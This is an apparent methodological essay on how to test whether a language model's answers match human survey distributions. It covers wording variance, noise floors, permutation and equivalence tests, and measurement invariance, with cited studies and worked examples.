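A model's answers may come close to a survey result because one wording happened to produce a close match, or because the researcher tried many settings and kept the best. Ruling out these explanations requires a stricter procedure, and most of the methods it needs already exist in survey research and psychological testing. Most of the cost is in surveying people, since a thousand more human respondents cost much more than a thousand more answers from a model.

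### Deciding what to match

Before collecting answers, the researcher should write down the population, the date, the family of question versions and which of the four targets the model should match. For Pew's question about AI, these might be American adults, June 2026, the current wording with the order of "excited" and "concerned" rotated, and the fixed-instrument target. The plan should also specify how to read out the model's answers, how to treat refusals and how to measure the distance between distributions, since each choice can change the result.

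*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* shows how much freedom a researcher has without such a plan. It combined nine models with different sampling settings, amounts of demographic detail and ways of grouping the questions, which gave 252 defensible ways to simulate the same 85 people. Settings that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. The paper also used 66 alternative settings to repeat part of a published simulation of American survey respondents. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have reported a poor match or a good one.

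The survey's date matters for the model as well as the public. If the results were already online when the developer collected the training text, the model may be repeating them, so a later survey is a better test. Writing the plan takes almost no effort, but it prevents researchers from changing their method afterwards to improve the score. They can still tune their settings on one set of questions if they report the results for a different set.

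### Changing the wording for people as well

Next, the researcher gives several wordings of each question, such as Rugg's two questions about speeches against democracy, to random groups of people and to the model. Without the human answers, no one can tell whether the model's reaction to a new wording is an error or a good imitation of how people react.

| | Opposed, "allow" wording | Opposed, "forbid" wording | Shift (points) |
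|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1941 | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Model A | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Model B | 64.5% | 64.5% | 0 |
| Model C | 54% | 75% | −21 |

All three models match the human average over the two wordings, but only model A's answers shift with the wording as people's did. Model C's differ from the human result by 21 points on each question.

The researcher should also test prompt changes that ought not to affect the answers. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that a match between a model and people must hold when the prompt changes but the thing being measured does not. Lin cites a 2025 experiment in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. More extensive changes are harder to classify. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses typos, line breaks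 and synonyms to test a single prompt, but treats a restructured prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test. Researchers will disagree about how to classify some changes, which is a good reason to list the prompt versions in advance.

This step is expensive because small shifts require large samples. Measuring a shift to within about 3 points takes roughly 4,300 people, divided between two versions. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) paid 2,058 Americans $37 each for the *Twin-2K-500* surveys, which took about 2.4 hours in total, or about 25 cents a minute. At that rate, paying 4,300 people for a ten-minute survey would cost about $11,000, and the survey could include experiments on dozens of questions. Those participants were online volunteers, and a randomly recruited panel like Pew's would cost more.

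Model answers can replace only a few of the people a survey needs. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used human answers to correct a model's average error, and assigned more people to questions where the model was less informative. In two datasets, this method matched the precision of a conventional survey with about 10% fewer people.

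### Separating wording from chance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats a measurement as one draw from a larger set that the researcher would have accepted instead. Here, that set is the family of wordings. The researcher estimates how much each source of variation contributes, then works out which design would reduce the total most. For the average answer to one question, roughly:

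variance of the estimate = wording variance ÷ number of wordings + sampling variance ÷ number of samples

Suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time, averaged over the whole family of wordings. Its share of yes answers has a standard deviation of 0.10 between wordings, so the wording variance is 0.01. The sampling variance of a single yes-or-no answer is about 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The researcher can collect 1,000 answers.

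| Design | Wording part | Sampling part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 samples | 0.0100 | 0.00024 | 0.10 |
| 5 wordings, 200 samples each | 0.0020 | 0.00024 | 0.05 |
| 20 wordings, 50 samples each | 0.0005 | 0.00024 | 0.03 |
| 100 wordings, 10 samples each | 0.0001 | 0.00024 | 0.02 |

If a survey uses only one wording, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 3 points. The real margin is about 20 points, so the reported 95% interval would contain the true average only about a quarter of the time. Collecting a million answers to that wording would make the interval even less likely to contain the true average, because it would shrink to a fraction of a point around the result for that wording.

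*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this effect in real data. Language models judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and Messing calculated 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. The intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

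To estimate the wording variance, the researcher has to repeat each wording. Suppose a researcher samples each of 20 wordings 50 times, and the share of yes answers has a variance of 0.0148 across wordings. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.24 ÷ 50, or 0.0048, so the remaining 0.01 comes from the wordings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that researchers can't calculate the noise in a design with a single run per condition. A researcher who takes one answer as typical of a prompt will mistake chance differences for effects of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to a known error in experimental psychology.

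A valid measurement needs more than a handful of wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) finds that three wordings give an imprecise estimate of the variance between wordings. If the effects of wording are normally distributed, an estimated standard deviation of 0.10 from three wordings is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.05 to the largest value possible. With 20 wordings, the range is about 0.08 to 0.15.

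Adding questions reduces only some of the error. Messing's full formula splits a prompt's effect into a part specific to each question and a part that all questions share. The specific part tends to cancel out over many questions, but the shared part remains. If a layout makes a model more likely to agree with everything, a test with 1,498 questions in that layout has the same bias as a test with ten.

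How much the wording matters also depends on the task. In a safety test where language models judged chatbot replies, Messing found that the prompt's wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. In a multiple-choice knowledge test, prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. These figures exclude a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that when models labeled business texts, choices such as the phrasing and the model moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

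Neither study measured opinions, so a researcher can't reuse their figures and should run a small pilot instead, as Messing recommends. The pilot can also keep the researcher from paying for measurements that add little precision. In the safety test, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions raised the cost to 120 times the original for a further reduction of only 5%.

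The same reasoning applies to the human sample. With 2,000 people, a researcher could give each of 20 wordings to 100 people. The average over the wordings would have a margin of sampling error of about 2 points, but the result for each wording would have a margin of about 10. Many small groups are therefore better for estimating the average over a family of wordings, while a few large ones are better for measuring a particular shift.

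Using the same wordings for people and the model can make the comparison more precise. If a wording shifts both sets of answers by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. If the shifts are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, the gap will vary between wordings with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes relative reliability, which ignores errors that shift every score equally, from absolute reliability, which counts every source of error. Measuring distributional pluralism requires absolute reliability, but some published figures are for relative reliability, a less demanding standard.

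### The best and worst scores to expect

Even a perfect model would differ slightly from a survey, because the survey is a sample. The distance between two human samples gives a noise floor. Two surveys as large as Pew's, drawn from an unchanged public, would differ on the AI question by a total variation distance of about 0.01 on average. Pew's results from June 2025 and June 2026 were 0.02 apart. A model that scores 0.01 is therefore not meaningfully better than one that scores 0.02.

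When there is only one survey, the researcher can split it in half and use the distance between the halves as the floor. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* did this for two psychological scales and found Wasserstein distances of 0.05 and 0.03 between the halves, compared with 0.19 and 0.07 for the models. This floor is rough because each half had only about 42 people. It is also too lenient, because a perfect model with unlimited samples would be, on average, only half as far from the full survey as the two halves are from each other. The model would have no sampling error, and the full survey has less than either half.

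A researcher also needs to know what an uninformed guess would score. When Moon and colleagues simulated Korean shoppers' choice of noodle brand, the best model had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014 from the human answers. Predicting the overall brand shares under every promotion gave 0.074, and giving each brand an equal share gave 0.109. The model had therefore captured something about how promotions affect choices. Always naming the most popular brand under each promotion got the favorite right every time but scored 0.216, worse than equal shares.

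When researchers test how accurately a model predicts particular people's answers, they often use the consistency of those people's own answers on a retest as the ceiling. Toubia and colleagues asked their participants 88 of the questions again a few weeks later. They then gave a language model each person's other answers and had it predict their answers to the repeated questions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan analyzed 68 of these questions on a scale where 1 means identical answers and 0 means answers as far apart as possible. People's two sets of answers scored 0.82, and the model's predictions scored 0.76.

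Guesses also score well on this scale, so the model's 93% of what is possible makes it look better than it is. In Toubia and colleagues' test, which used a different model and a slightly different set of questions, random guessing scored 0.59, the model 0.72 and the human retest 0.82. The model thus covered 56% of the distance from guessing to the retest. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used 49 items from the same dataset and predicted each person's answer with the average of everyone else's. This scored 0.76, while the model scored 0.73 even though it had information about each person.

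Retest agreement isn't a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy either, because the earlier answer is also noisy. If everyone gives a preferred answer 87% of the time, two answers from the same person will agree 77% of the time, but a model that always predicted the preferred answer would be right 87% of the time. The ceiling also differs between questions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that questions people answered less consistently tended to be harder for the model too, so a single average ceiling can understate the model's performance on some questions and overstate it on others.

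Accuracy about individuals can conflict with matching a distribution. Suppose 60% of people answer yes. A model that always answers yes will agree with 60% of them, while a model that answers yes at random 60% of the time will agree with 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second model matches the distribution perfectly but is less accurate about individuals. Ahn and colleagues make the related point that shuffling a model's predictions among the people destroys its accuracy about individuals but leaves the distribution unchanged.

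We can therefore infer little about distributional pluralism from the figures of 0.82 and 0.76. A retest does show how consistent simulated respondents should be, and how far the public's topline moves when the same people answer again, which gives another noise floor. For the repeated questions, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61% of the variation around each item's average was stable and 39% was noise.

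### Testing whether a difference is real

Ordinary significance tests can be badly misleading with simulated respondents. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, May 2026) studies "generative surveying", in which companies show messages to simulated customers instead of real ones. The sign test, a standard method, counts how many customers prefer each message and treats their preferences as independent. But simulated customers share one model and read the same phrasings, so a phrasing that happens to influence the model's output can shift most of their preferences at once.

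Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" into two halves and tested whether simulated shoppers' interest differed between them. Both halves describe the same product, so a test with a 5% error rate should find a difference about 5% of the time. Adding simulated shoppers made false findings more common. With ten shoppers, the sign test found a difference in at most 32% of trials. With 50, it found one in 31% to 72% of trials, depending on the model and design (excluding one model that always said yes).

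Their alternative is a permutation test that counts wordings instead of people:

1. Pair each wording of message A with a wording of message B, and average the difference in responses over all simulated people.
2. Average these differences over the pairs of wordings.
3. Reverse the sign of each pair's difference at random, as though A and B had swapped places, and recalculate the average. Repeat this many times.
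4. Calculate how often the shuffled average is at least as large as the real one, ignoring its sign. This share is the p-value.

The false-finding rate fell to between 1% and 8%. A researcher could use the same test on opinion questions, for example with matched paraphrases that use "forbid" and "allow", to see whether the model reacts to those words or only to the particular sentences around them.

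The test requires at least six pairs of wordings. With five, at least two of the 32 possible sign patterns always give an average as large in absolute value as the real one, so the exact p-value can't fall below 0.0625. Helm and Priebe report some significant results with five wordings, which is possible only if they estimated the p-value from random draws.

They also found that more wordings were a better use of money than more repetitions. With 50 simulated shoppers and 5,000 answers, tests with one Mistral model detected a difference between sneakers and boots 49% of the time with five wordings and 100% with twenty. But a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters leaned towards sneakers and a Qwen model of the same size towards boots, so the direction of the difference applies only to the model tested.

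To support a claim that a model matches the public, a researcher should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points, and test whether the data rule out a larger gap. Statisticians call this equivalence testing, and the usual version requires the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely within the tolerance. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small study will often miss a large gap.

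This standard is hard to meet. Suppose the human figure comes from 1,000 people and has a standard error of 0.015, while the model's figure comes from 20 wordings and has a standard error of 0.027. The interval then extends about 5.1 points on either side of the observed gap, so the study could not establish a match within 5 points even if the two figures were identical. With 100 wordings, it could establish a match if the observed gap were no more than about 1 point.

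*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) claims that, in its worked example of a political survey, 100 human answers and 123 model answers per condition confirm a match to within 0.02. On a yes-or-no question with an even split, the measured gap between human and model answers would have a standard error of about 0.07 with samples of that size, which is far too large to support the claim.

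### Whether the answers mean the same thing

Measurement invariance is the condition that an instrument measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. Psychologists test it with several questions about one trait. For each question:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + error

Configural invariance requires the same questions to group together for people and models. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that each answer depends on the trait equally strongly in both groups. Scalar invariance adds the requirement of equal baselines, without which a person and a model with the same level of the trait could give different answers on average.

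Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared people's answers to personality questionnaires with those of models imitating the same people. The questions mostly grouped similarly for people and models, but no comparison with people reached metric invariance. More than half the questions had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger for the models. This fits other evidence that simulated people's answers are too strongly correlated.

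*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports a better result for an easier comparison, between simulated men and simulated women. It found metric invariance and limited support for scalar invariance. A questionnaire may therefore work similarly for simulated men and women without working as it does for real people.

A researcher needs invariance to claim that a model represents the public's views on a subject such as free speech, but not to predict the answers to one exact question. Invariance tests require several questions and many respondents, so a researcher must simulate individuals to use them.

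An easier check is to ask about the same opinion in several ways. If a model matches the public on whether the government should allow extreme speeches, it should also match on concrete cases, such as a rally in a public park. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measured tendencies such as caution and wordiness using both direct statements and short scenarios. The two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07, which is why one format isn't enough.

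For a chatbot, the researcher must also check what the model writes in ordinary use. Contreras gave the models everyday requests and had 151 people rate the replies. The models' descriptions of themselves were highly consistent across runs, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. The study covered styles of behavior rather than political opinions. The correlation might be higher for political opinions, but a researcher would have to test that.

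Human raters are important. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness to users correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but only 0.18 with ratings by people. With 25 models, this difference was only just statistically significant. Still, a researcher who relied on language models as judges might have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate. The human ratings cost $2.50 per person, or less than $400 in total.

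Consistent ratings are not necessarily valid. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model read 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI and score how concerned each author was about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs gave almost identical scores, with a reliability above 0.99, but the scores correlated only weakly with the same authors' survey answers, at between 0.03 and 0.18. The model may have read the texts correctly, since organizations can express more concern in public than they report in a survey. Even so, it would have been wrong to use the scores as survey answers.

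### Averages that no user sees

One objection to this approach is that an average over 20 wordings doesn't describe any actual use of the model. A user types one question, and a company that builds a product chooses one prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* points out that a deployed system uses one phrasing and is subject to whatever error comes with it. If a model answers yes 90% of the time with one wording and 10% with another, the average of 50% doesn't describe its behavior with either wording.

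If a company always uses the same prompt, the researcher should test that prompt instead of averaging over a family of wordings. This removes the wording variance from the calculation, but the result applies only to that prompt. Most chatbots receive many phrasings, and an average weighted by how common each phrasing is describes the answers users receive as a group, though not any individual answer.

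The researcher can also calculate the distance for each wording before averaging, so that the average doesn't hide differences between wordings. Suppose people split evenly under both wordings in the example. The distance between the model's average answer and theirs is zero, but the distance is 0.4 with each wording, so the average distance is 0.4. Reporting the average distance together with the worst case shows what an individual user might encounter. Sampling error will inflate these distances when the human groups are small, so the researcher should compare them with the noise floor for groups of that size.

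### How far existing benchmarks go

Much published work omits even the less demanding steps. Messing surveyed ten AI benchmarks and found none that measured how much of the variance came from prompts. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used models in place of people. By their criteria, 35 evaluated only averages, 11 also evaluated distributions, and 6 compared predictions with individuals' answers. None of those six reported how well a guess based on the average answer would have done.

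Papers in leading social science journals have similar gaps. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) found 27 papers in eight journals that used language models for a total of 50 measurement tasks, mostly labeling texts. Eight of the tasks had no reported validation, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind of validation, usually a comparison with human labels or another accepted measure.

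Recent opinion benchmarks do some of these steps well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests four models on two large surveys. It calculates the human distributions from all respondents instead of a small sample, and runs each prompt twice to measure random variation. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares two readout methods on 1,680 distributions, one per combination of question and demographic group. One method is closer to the human answers in 77% of them. The table compares some of this work with the steps above.

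| Work | What it contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA | Named populations and surveys | Human answers to several versions of each question |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* | Large human samples and repeated runs | Enough prompts to estimate wording variance |
| Bang and colleagues | A human retest and a second human sample | Human answers to the reworded questions |
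| Helm and Priebe | Many wordings and a suitable test | Any human answers |
| Zhang and Ma | Invariance tests against real people | Opinion questions |

The most common gap is a lack of human answers to more than one wording of a question, and a single study could fill much of it. Suppose 4,000 people each answered 30 questions, seeing one of 20 versions of each question at random, and 1,000 of them answered again a few weeks later. Each version would have about 200 answers from the first round. If each interview took ten minutes, paying the participants would cost about $13,000 at the Twin-2K-500 rate, and researchers could reuse the answers to test later models as long as public opinion had not changed.
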